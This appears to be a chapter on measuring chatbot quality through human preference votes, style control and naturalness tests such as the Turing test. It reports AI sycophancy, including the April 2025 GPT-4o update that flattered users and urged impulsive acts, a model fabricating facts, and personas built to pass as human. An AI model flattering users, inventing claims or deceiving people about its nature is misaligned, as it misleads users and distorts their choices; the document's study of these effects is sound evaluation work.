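How much factual errors matter in a preference test depends on what people talk about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations, mostly about things like recipes, cities to visit, feelings or politics. Only 12 responses made factual claims, but 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, and some were statistics that even reputable sources repeat. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But another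 user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up. Fifty conversations are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that raters who choose their own topics will sometimes know enough to catch errors that a stranger would miss.

Raters can also misjudge qualities that nobody can look up, such as empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median judgement was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% may exaggerate how often individual crowdworkers misjudge replies, because the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of readers. Four readers who each independently had a 15%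 chance of misjudging a reply would produce the same figure. Averaging many votes would outweigh occasional misreadings, but it wouldn't correct one that most raters share.

### What raters reward

Raters may notice a fault but not care much about it. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to score replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the user's request did.

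In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Arena votes from 2023. They had GPT-4-Turbo label replies for 29 properties, then estimated how each property affected the vote if the replies were otherwise alike. A reply with fewer severe errors than its rival had a 63% chance of winning. The chance was 52% for a reply with fewer moderate errors and 49% for one with fewer minor errors. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the replies, the figures were 76%, 58% and 50%.

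These figures can't separate raters who missed an error from raters who noticed it but didn't mind. Not minding may be reasonable, since a minor error in a good travel plan hardly matters. Li and colleagues also found that people disliked replies that admitted limits and liked replies that supported their own stance. The dislike of admitted limits may be reasonable too, because a user who gets "I can't help with that" from one model and a decent attempt from another has good reason to choose the attempt.

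The most detailed recent evidence is more favourable to raters. Prolific's June 2026 report on HUMAINE covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. To find out what raters preferred, Prolific had a language model score the conversations on fourteen features, including how verbose the chatbot was, how sycophantic it was, and how well it achieved the user's goal, which the report calls substance.

Prolific then picked out two kinds of vote. In a "taste win", the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery. In a "cheap win", the winner was less effective but longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1, with a 95% interval of 2.39 to 2.60.

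That ratio does not mean that 71% of votes went to the better answer. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided on such surface qualities rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 to nearly 9% in 2026, while the gap between taste wins and cheap wins shrank from about ten percentage points to six. If these figures use the same definitions, the two kinds together made up only about a quarter of votes, and by 2026 taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by less than two to one. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, so that flattery or length decides more of the close contests.

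### Reading the odds ratios

Prolific measures the effect of each feature with an odds ratio. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 58% win rate has odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38. The odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change when the feature changes by one standard deviation of the difference between the two conversations. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. An odds ratio of 1.12 would raise a 50% win rate to 52.8%, or a 58% win rate to 60.7%.

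| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Win rate in an otherwise even match (within models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures compare winners with losers regardless of which models they were. This can mislead because models differ in many ways. If a popular model flatters people, flattery will look effective even if people like the model for its humor. The within-model figures also adjust for each model's Bradley–Terry strength. They show whether a model does better than its strength predicts when the sycophancy gap between it and its opponent is larger than usual in its favor.

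Prolific concludes that about 60% of the pooled sycophancy effect is an artefact of weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards. If the sycophantic models were weak, they would lose more often, and adjusting for strength would raise the odds ratio. Instead it fell from 1.33 to 1.12, which implies that the more sycophantic models tended to win more often. If they won for other reasons, 1.12 is the better estimate. But if flattery helped them win in general, their strength scores already include part of its effect, and 1.12 is too low. Prolific's statement that the pooled figure more than doubles the "real size" of the effect therefore assumes that these models won for other reasons, which the votes can't confirm.

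Sycophancy has a modest effect on a single vote, smaller than that of substance. But Prolific found that sycophancy had almost no correlation with substance (0.04) and that its effect didn't change after allowing for substance. So greater usefulness doesn't explain why people chose flattering answers. Well-calibrated answers, which expressed about as much confidence as they should, were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that assertive replies got higher quality scores.

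A model judge produced all of these content scores, so the favorable finding about substance is less certain. A judge that fails to detect a confident false claim will give the answer a high score for substance, and a rater who believes the claim will vote for that answer. The analysis would count that vote as a taste win. Prolific avoided one kind of circularity by scoring features other than the ones participants had rated, but only a fact-check or an expert could rule out errors that raters and the judge share.

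### Reasoning models and chat

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, ranked in the bottom half by preference in HUMAINE. This was surprising because the judge gave their individual answers top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness. Prolific describes these models as "careful and clinical" and says that people tend to choose the response that "feels alive". In its data, engagement was one of the features that separated the best-liked models from the rest.

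Similarly, Scale AI reports that GPT-5's rank fell as its reasoning effort rose across the three levels tested, both with and without adjustments for style.

The low rankings mainly reflect what people asked for, so they are weak evidence that the raters judged badly. In comparisons between Claude models with and without extended thinking, Scale AI found that thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easier ones. Most prompts on SEAL Showdown needed no more than a school or undergraduate education. A model can't gain much by thinking harder about a name for a cat, and its answer may come out stiffer. A company that wants a model for legal research would learn little from these rankings.

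### The limit on predicting votes

Prolific also tried to predict which of two models a participant would choose from the conversations alone, but accuracy never passed about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that read both conversations side by side improved accuracy by about one point. Dividing raters into hidden types didn't help. In another attempt, a language model explained votes it had been shown and turned its explanations into new features, such as whether a reply commits to a recommendation. The explanations sounded convincing but were rationalisations, and predictions got 1.4 points worse when Prolific scored those features without showing the votes.

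The remaining third of votes could reflect qualities the features don't capture, such as whether advice suited the person's circumstances, or inconsistent voting. Prolific doesn't claim to know which, and plans to have the same people repeat the same comparisons.

In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again 68% of the time, which gives a rough idea of what such a study could find. If people always chose the same side in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest, they would repeat 68% of their votes, and even the best possible predictor would be right only 68% of the time. If they instead had an 80% chance of choosing one particular side in every comparison, they would again repeat 68% of their votes ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), but the best possible predictor would be right 80% of the time. Other mixtures fall in between. By this estimate, an accuracy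 of 66% could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points below the best possible.

The test had only 75 comparisons, so the 95% Wilson interval for the repeat rate runs from about 57% to 77%, even before allowing for clustering. It also used different people and a different task. But, as one would expect, people who had first called a reply "much better" chose the same side again more often (73.9%) than those who had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

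### Length, formatting and style control

HUMAINE's result on length conflicts with Scale AI's from September 2025. In Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If left or right placement makes no difference, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer reply won about 77% of decisive votes. Users also favoured richer formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) likewise report that human evaluators are biased towards lists, bold text, links and emojis.

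Differences between models don't fully explain the conflict, because Scale AI still found a preference for longer replies after controlling for each system's strength. The two projects may have measured different things, since Scale AI counted tokens in single replies and Prolific used a judge's scores for whole conversations. If the judge marked answers as verbose only when they were longer than necessary, both results could be right, because people may like extra information and dislike padding. HUMAINE's participants praised some models as more thorough and complained about the same models' "walls of text". Hosking and colleagues also found that people liked longer replies up to the point where repetition became a problem. The users differed too, as Scale AI's had a median age of 31 and nearly 89% had a college degree, while HUMAINE sampled the general population of two countries.

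Many leaderboards now try to remove such effects with style control. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced it there in August 2024. LMSYS (2024) adjusted for the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The method adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=s_A-s_B+\gamma_1d_1+\gamma_2d_2+\dots$$

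Each $d$ is the difference between the two replies in one feature, such as the number of tokens, and each $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of that feature on the log-odds of winning. The scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ then predict how often A would beat B if the two replies had the same length and formatting.

The developer's 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.32 in log-odds. If A's replies are usually longer and the extra length accounts for 0.25 of that lead, A's style-controlled lead is only 0.07, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%.

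Adjustments of this kind have changed the rankings of well-known models. According to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models after the adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On SEAL Showdown, adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without formatting, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone.

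Whether 58% or 52% better summarises the developer's test depends on why A's replies are longer. If A repeats the question and adds a paragraph of pleasantries, 52% is closer to what the developer wants to know. If A's recipe explains how to tell when the chicken is cooked and B's doesn't, the adjustment penalises A for useful content. The formula treats both cases the same way because both add tokens. An analyst who counts length as style is therefore making a judgement about quality. Formatting raises the same question, since numbered steps help someone assembling a wardrobe but would look odd in a letter of condolence.

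Users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with more thorough work. Adjusting for loading time seems easy to defend because few people value slowness in itself, but the adjustment would penalise slow replies unfairly if they are also better in ways that the model doesn't measure.

An experiment that showed raters the same text with and without headings could separate style from content more cleanly. Without such an experiment, it is safest to publish both the raw and adjusted results and say what the adjustment includes.

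Prolific's version of style control made little difference to its ranking. Its "taste board" ranks models after removing the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. This ranking correlates at 0.99 with the ordinary one, although a few models moved noticeably, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from fifth to tenth. But if every company trained its models to flatter a little more, the order could stay the same while all of the models got worse.

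### Separate questions and the halo effect

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by asking about each quality separately. HUMAINE's participants compared the two models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the interaction went, and trust and ethics, then named an overall winner. In principle, the answers should show whether a model won because it was useful or because it was pleasant.

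People's answers to the separate questions tend to follow their general impression, which psychologists call the halo effect. Prolific used factor analysis, which identifies a few hidden variables behind a set of related answers, and found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, each correlation would be about 0.6. Five answers from one person therefore provide much less evidence than five independent answers would. When a developer reports that A won "on all four dimensions and overall", the five results may all reflect a single preference.

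This 65% may well be close to the 66% limit on predicting votes by coincidence, though Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The 65% is a share of variance, while the 66% is a rate of correct guesses, which would be 50% with random guessing, so there is no arithmetic reason for the two to match.

Ratings of different qualities can also be correlated because the qualities themselves are. A chatbot that understands the question is likely to be both more useful and easier to talk to. To separate this from a halo effect, Hosking and colleagues included replies that the same model had written to a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and crowdworkers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked the irrelevant replies as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. They did not mark them down for repetition,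 so the halo effect influenced some judgements more than others.

HUMAINE's participants could separate the qualities to some extent too. In about 42% of votes, the participant preferred the same model on nearly every dimension, and in 41% they preferred one model on some dimensions and called the rest ties. In the remaining 17%, they preferred the losing model on at least one dimension, as when someone picked the friendlier chatbot but trusted the other more. Those participants were also a little less keen to use the winner again, with an average rating of 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when the dimensions agreed.

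Asking people more questions can change their overall answer. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores were more closely related to specific errors when the same people had just checked for them. The developer can avoid this by asking different people for the overall scores and the error checks, as Hosking and colleagues did for their main quality scores. People who only check facts haven't picked a response they might want to defend, though a confident tone can still mislead them.

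### What people would choose later

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before the launch of the new version of GPT-4o had looked good. In an A/B test, where the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, a small number of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this "the wrong call". It also believes that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed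 to the sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's account shows that real users with their own questions, the raters a developer would most like to have, can approve of a change that the company regrets within days. The account gives no win rates and doesn't measure harm to users.

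A shopping experiment shows how an immediate judgement can differ from a later one. *RLHS* (2025) compared a chatbot trained on feedback given straight after a conversation with one trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. A language model supplied the feedback for both. Then 200 people each used one of the chatbots to look for a product that met a set requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

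| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If the ratings are approximately normal, the published averages and standard deviations give rough win rates. A randomly drawn rating of the chatbot trained with hindsight would be higher than one of the other chatbot about 49% of the time before people knew the outcome and 71% of the time afterwards. A preference test at the end of the conversation would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots.

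The experiment was designed to make this failure likely, because people couldn't inspect the products and so couldn't detect a false claim until it was too late. The risk is lower in many real conversations. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works. If they do this before voting, their immediate vote already reflects the result.

Personal advice is harder to check, and flattery can more easily influence how people judge it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where most readers on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with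 a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in both the imagined and the real conflicts they were 13% more likely to want to return to a sycophantic chatbot. They also felt 25–62% more in the right and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both of these effects were smallest in the real conflicts. In messages to the other person, 50% of people who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

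Those results show a conflict between liking advice and acting well on it, but they have two limits. Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the supportive chatbot was right.

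*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots that used the same underlying model. After a short conversation about a personal problem with each, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that it gave the most useful advice.

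In a separate experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of the three chatbots over three weeks or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between users of the different chatbots. The harm was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. But people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful throughout, so a second vote at the end would probably have had the same winner. A delayed vote therefore helps only if people have since learned something relevant to the choice, as the shoppers had.

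Data from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations flagged for a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The flags indicate a risk, not an observed harm, and many users never give a rating.

Sycophancy will also distort a preference test more on some prompts than on others. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test made up of coding questions would give chatbots fewer opportunities to flatter the user than one made up of questions about marriage.

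### When preference is part of quality

These objections apply less to qualities that exist only in the user's reaction, such as whether a chatbot is enjoyable, its tone feels friendly or its reply is too long for the person reading it. If people enjoy talking to A more than to B, A is the more enjoyable chatbot, and an expert who finds its jokes tiresome counts as just one more rater. A preference test measures these qualities directly, provided that the raters resemble the users and are asked about the quality being measured.

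In many conversations, the better response is largely the one the user prefers. People chat to pass the time, or want ideas for a birthday party, and would find it strange if a researcher told them they had enjoyed the wrong reply. The alternative to counting their votes is usually to have a developer or a panel of experts decide what they should like. Still, one ranking may not suit everyone. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

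Votes are only partial evidence of clarity. Readers are the best judges of whether an explanation was easy to follow, but they may wrongly think they understand compound interest after reading it. A developer who claims that A explains things more clearly could ask readers to work out the interest on a loan after reading each explanation. For medical or legal advice, where users can't check the answer, the developer needs expert review as well as votes.

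Feeling understood also has some value, even when the chatbot agrees too readily. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the people who chose the sycophantic chatbot said that it understood them best, and their reports are strong evidence of whether they felt understood. Their choice supports a developer's claim that people feel more understood by such a chatbot, but not a claim that it gives better advice. Most of the people who chose it weren't claiming that it did.

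## Measuring naturalness

Preference votes can show that people enjoy talking to chatbot A more than chatbot B, but not that A sounds more natural, because people often like replies that no person would have written. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot sounds natural has to ask raters about naturalness directly. Researchers have used several different questions for this, which are easy to confuse.

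Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they don't want any advice today, and later writes "I didn't get the job". Chatbot A says that this must be disappointing after three interviews and offers to help write an email asking for feedback. Chatbot B says "oh no. after THREE interviews?? their loss". A rater could reasonably answer four questions about this pair as follows.

| Question | Choice | Reason |
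|---|---|---|
| Which response do you prefer? | A | It offers something useful |
| Which sounds more human? | B | Friends write to each other like this |
| Which fits this conversation better? | B | The user didn't want advice |
| Which speaker is the human? | A | The rater suspects that someone told a chatbot to type like a teenager |

Raters need to see more than the last message to judge how well a response fits the conversation. The question of which speaker is human has a correct answer, at least when one of them is a person, so raters will use their beliefs about machines as well as their sense of how people talk.

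### Preferred replies and human replies

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 annotators pairs of answers to the same question, one a real answer from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit and the other AI-generated. They asked which answer seemed more human-written and which the annotators would rather like or endorse. The AI answer won on the first question in 6.7% of 134 pairs and on the second in 60.4%. The verdict reversed between the two questions for 56.7% of the pairs.

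Chance can't explain that gap. The published 95% intervals, which match Wilson's formula, are 3.6% to 12.3% for human-likeness and 52.0% to 68.3% for preference. They appear to be calculated by counting each pair once, so they allow for the choice of pairs but not the choice of annotators. Both questions appeared on the same screen, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one may have influenced the other. For example, someone who has just labelled an answer as AI might make a point of judging its content separately.

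Human-likeness and preference can increase together. When the researchers had a model rewrite the AI answers to remove laboured explanations, the new versions won 31.1% of comparisons on human-likeness and 67.4% on preference, both higher than before.

In *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), users also tended to prefer replies with a less human-like tone, across more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets. The paper measured tone by having a small language model estimate how much more likely a text was to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". In a follow-up study, people complained that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made replies longer without adding information, and that it was misleading for a chatbot to claim to imagine a feeling. These complaints are sensible for an assistant but would be strange if made about a friend.

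Preference may also depend on whether the rater has worked out which text a human wrote. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators preferred human text when they could clearly identify it and otherwise tended to favour AI text. One Russian annotator who identified every news text correctly preferred the human ones, while two less accurate colleagues preferred the AI ones. Three annotators are very few, but their choices suggest that blinded and unblinded preference tests could produce different winners.

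Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain why training a model on preferences can make it less like a person even if people wrote all the training text. Let $p_H(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person would give reply $y$ to message $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ measure how much people like that reply. If a model starts out replying exactly as people do, the usual kind of preference training aims for

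$$p_P(y\mid x)\propto p_H(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets preferences pull the model further from its starting point. Suppose that people write a brief reply 80% of the time and a thorough one 20% of the time, and that the preference term gives thorough replies four times the weight. The two kinds then have equal weight ($0.2\times4=0.8$), so the trained model writes thorough replies half the time. Each of its replies could have come from a person, but it is thorough two and a half times as often as people are.

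The two distributions match only if people like all the replies equally. Yuan and colleagues tested this with models trained on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Weighting popular answers more heavily made the models better at predicting votes and worse at predicting what other people would write. If naturalness means resembling what a person would say, some changes that raise a chatbot's preference win rate will therefore lower its naturalness.

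### A voice with and without context

Tests of speech show clearly that two questions can get different answers. *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) describes two listening studies of a speech model from Sesame, a company that builds voice companions. Listeners compared a generated clip with a human recording from Expresso, a collection of expressive speech, on a seven-point scale. Sesame paid 80 people, who each rated about 15 examples.

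In one study, listeners heard only the two clips and chose the one that "feels more like human speech". They had no clear preference. In the other, listeners also got the preceding 90 seconds of the conversation as audio and text, and chose the "more appropriate continuation of the conversation". They consistently favoured the human recording.

Sesame took the even split in the first study as a sign that naturalness is "saturated", meaning the test can no longer distinguish the model from a person. That applies only to isolated clips. A person can say "You're leaving already?" with disappointment or with relief, and both sound human. If the speaker has spent the previous 90 seconds hinting that the guest should go, only relief makes sense. The human speakers had the advantage of knowing the context. A model that picked a believable delivery at random would do well in the first study and badly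 in the second.

However, the second study changed both the context and the question, so the studies can't show how much of the shift came from each. Asking listeners which clip sounded more human after playing the 90 seconds would have helped separate the two effects. The generated clips might still have sounded human to listeners who thought them inappropriate.

It is also hard to tell how precise the results are. Sesame shows the win rates in a chart, but the text gives no vote counts or intervals. It also doesn't explain how listeners were divided between the studies, how many different clips they heard or how ratings at the midpoint of the scale were treated. Eighty people rating 15 examples each would produce about 1,200 ratings. If half belonged to each study and all were independent and decisive, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. If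 ratings by the same listener had a correlation of 0.1, and each listener gave all 15 ratings in one study, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The even split could then be consistent with a real preference of 55% for the human recordings, and it wouldn't establish equality under the 45% to 55% margin used earlier.

### The Turing test as a pairwise test

Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game is a pairwise comparison between a person and a machine. An interrogator exchanges text messages with both without seeing them, then decides which is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the person.

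Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, played between undergraduates or between paid online participants. Some models received only basic instructions and background information, while others also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table combines both groups of participants and adds Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

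| Machine | Games | Win rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 72.8% | 67% to 78% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 247 | 56.3% | 50% to 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 123 | 38.2% | 30% to 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 35.5% | 28% to 44% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23.3% | 17% to 31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21.6% | 15% to 30% |

The intervals are more trustworthy than in most preference tests because each vote on GPT-4.5 with the persona came from a different interrogator, in a new conversation. However, the same human witness could appear in several games.

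The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. A figure for how human a chatbot seems therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, just as the BlenderBot figures of 93% and 54% applied only to particular test formats. A company can't use the 73% to advertise a customer service bot that runs on the same model with different instructions.

It is tempting to read 73% as "more natural than a person", but a perfect imitation of people would score 50%. Suppose that 30% of human witnesses use slang and the machine always does. If only one witness uses slang, interrogators pick that one 80% of the time, and otherwise they guess. The machine's win rate is then

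$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.5=71\%$$

A machine that used slang in 30% of its games, as people do, would win half its games. The machine in the example wins more often because it behaves the way interrogators expect a person to, even though this makes it less like the average person.

Jones and Bergen similarly argue that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from their idea of an AI. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. The human witnesses weren't told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and the researchers suggest that they might have equalled the model if they had been.

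A score above 50% is still a pass, because people also differ in how human they seem in a chat window, and a witty person might beat most others in the same test. The result is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could convince strangers in a short conversation that it was a person. However, interrogators never said which witness they would rather talk to. A witness who gives short, evasive answers in lower case may seem human without being pleasant to talk to.

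These models are old, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games, so they used GPT-5, a 2025 model, with the same persona. It won 59.3% of 150 games, with a Wilson interval of 51% to 67%, and ELIZA won 16.8% of 95. Newer models may do better, but interrogators may also get better at spotting them. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

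### Training a chatbot to seem human

Transcripts from these Turing tests have since become training material. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) had GPT-5 compare the human and AI witnesses in 557 games and list how they differed. They reduced the list to 16 traits, such as brief, casual replies and small typing errors, and fitted a formula that combines them into a single human-likeness score.

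That formula correctly classified witnesses as human or AI about 77% of the time, whereas interrogators in the same games identified the human 55% of the time. The transcripts therefore contained differences between people and machines that most interrogators missed or misread, so interrogators' failure to tell the two apart doesn't show that they talk alike.

The researchers then used the score to train Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. To test the result, they recruited 69 online participants, who each played a doctor interviewing two chatbots side by side, with both chatbots playing the same patient. After at least two turns with each, the participant chose which seemed more human, with the options "certainly A", "likely A", "tie", "likely B" and "certainly B". This produced 326 valid comparisons.

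The trained model had a win rate of 61.78%, compared with 53.62% for the untrained version and 34.29% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These win rates are average scores, not shares of votes. A "certainly" vote gave the winner 1 point and the loser none, a "likely" vote gave them 0.75 and 0.25, and a tie gave each 0.5. A model that every voter found "likely" more human would win every comparison but have a win rate of 75%.

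The 61.78% also combines results against two opponents. Hasan and colleagues don't report head-to-head results or intervals for the human evaluation, but the number of comparisons between each pair can be calculated from the published totals. The trained model appeared in 227 comparisons, the untrained one in 207 and GPT-4o-mini in 218, so the trained model must have been compared with its untrained version 108 times and with GPT-4o-mini 119 times. More than half of its comparisons were therefore against GPT-4o-mini, which did worst.

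If the votes were independent, the interval for the pooled win rate would be no wider than about 55% to 68%, so the trained model was probably better than this mix of opponents. The evidence on whether the training helped comes from the 108 comparisons with the untrained version. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the published totals estimates the trained model's win rate in those comparisons at about 55%. If half the votes were "certainly" and half "likely", the margin for 108 direct comparisons would be about 7 percentage points either side. The training may well have made the model seem more human, but these results are also consistent with no effect.

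After the test, 55 participants described how they had decided. Their answers often mentioned more than one criterion:

| Criterion | Participants |
|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 24 |
| Brevity | 22 |
| Signs of AI, such as long dashes | 18 |
| Too much politeness or formality | 17 |
| Gut feeling | 14 |
| Casual language | 12 |
| Imperfections, such as filler words | 11 |

Several of these criteria are clues that a machine wrote the reply. A developer could gain votes by removing every em dash from a chatbot's replies, without improving the conversation. The criteria also overlap with the training score, which gives the most weight to brief, casual replies.

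In the older BlenderBot tests, the version with longer replies usually won on humanness. The tasks were different, but people's idea of what sounds human may also have changed. When chatbots gave short, dull answers, a longer reply may have suggested a person. Now that many chatbots answer simple questions with several paragraphs, a short reply may suggest one instead. If that is right, results from different years aren't comparable even when the question has the same wording.

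### How far raters agree

People disagree a great deal about whether a message sounds natural. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write user messages that were meant to be realistic for a safety test. Thirty-eight annotators rated 421 of the messages on a four-point scale from "completely natural" to "not at all natural", with three annotators per message. The researchers counted the top two ratings as natural and the bottom two as unnatural.

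By majority vote of three annotators, 82.1% of the messages were natural, and only 2.6% were unanimously judged unnatural. But the share of messages that individual annotators called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%. They judged different messages, which could account for a small part of that range. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between pairs of annotators, was only 0.057, barely above chance.

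Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if the annotators had kept their overall habits but assigned their labels at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two annotators each call 90% of messages natural. By chance, they would both say "natural" 81% of the time and both say "unnatural" 1% of the time, so $p_e$ is 82%. If they agree on 83% of messages, kappa is $0.01/0.18$, or about 0.06. If each had called half the messages natural, the same 83% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.66.

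Kappa can be low even when most labels match, because nearly all the messages fall into one category. A low kappa is still a sign of a problem. In the example, each annotator flags 10 of 100 messages as unnatural, but only one or two messages are flagged by both, so knowing which messages one annotator flagged barely helps predict which ones the other will flag.

Random labelling would have produced nearly the same results as the study published. If every annotator had labelled messages at random, calling each one natural with a probability of 73%, about 82% would have been natural by majority vote and 2% unnatural by unanimous vote. The published figures show that annotators were generally lenient, but they give little evidence of which messages were good.

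Zheng and colleagues report that only 14.2% of the disagreements involved the two extreme ratings. Most were between milder ratings, so annotators may have differed mainly in where they drew the line between "mostly natural" and "not really natural". Paired comparison should avoid much of that problem. Zhang and colleagues report kappas between 0.67 and 0.76 for the comparisons of AI answers with real forum answers, but those answers probably differed in obvious ways. Two good chatbots would be harder to tell apart, so their developer should measure agreement rather than assume it will be as high.

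### What short comparisons miss

Timing is much of what makes a conversation feel natural, and many tests remove it on purpose. In the Turing test by Jones and Bergen, the software delayed the models' messages according to their length, because an instant reply would have revealed the machine. Each participant could send only one message at a time, so nobody could interrupt or add an afterthought. These rules make the comparison of wording fairer, but the result can't show how natural people would find a voice assistant that talks over them.

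In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a spoken version with nine speech systems from 2025 or earlier. They recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds, and 397 people made 2,968 judgements. Listeners heard one conversation at a time and decided whether a particular speaker was human, so this wasn't a pairwise test. They judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese.

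The systems did badly even though the researchers had removed some likely giveaways. They evened out the pauses between speakers, partly to hide network delays, and excluded many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems couldn't imitate. They also dropped recordings in which a system said it was an AI. Without these steps, listeners might have spotted the systems even more easily.

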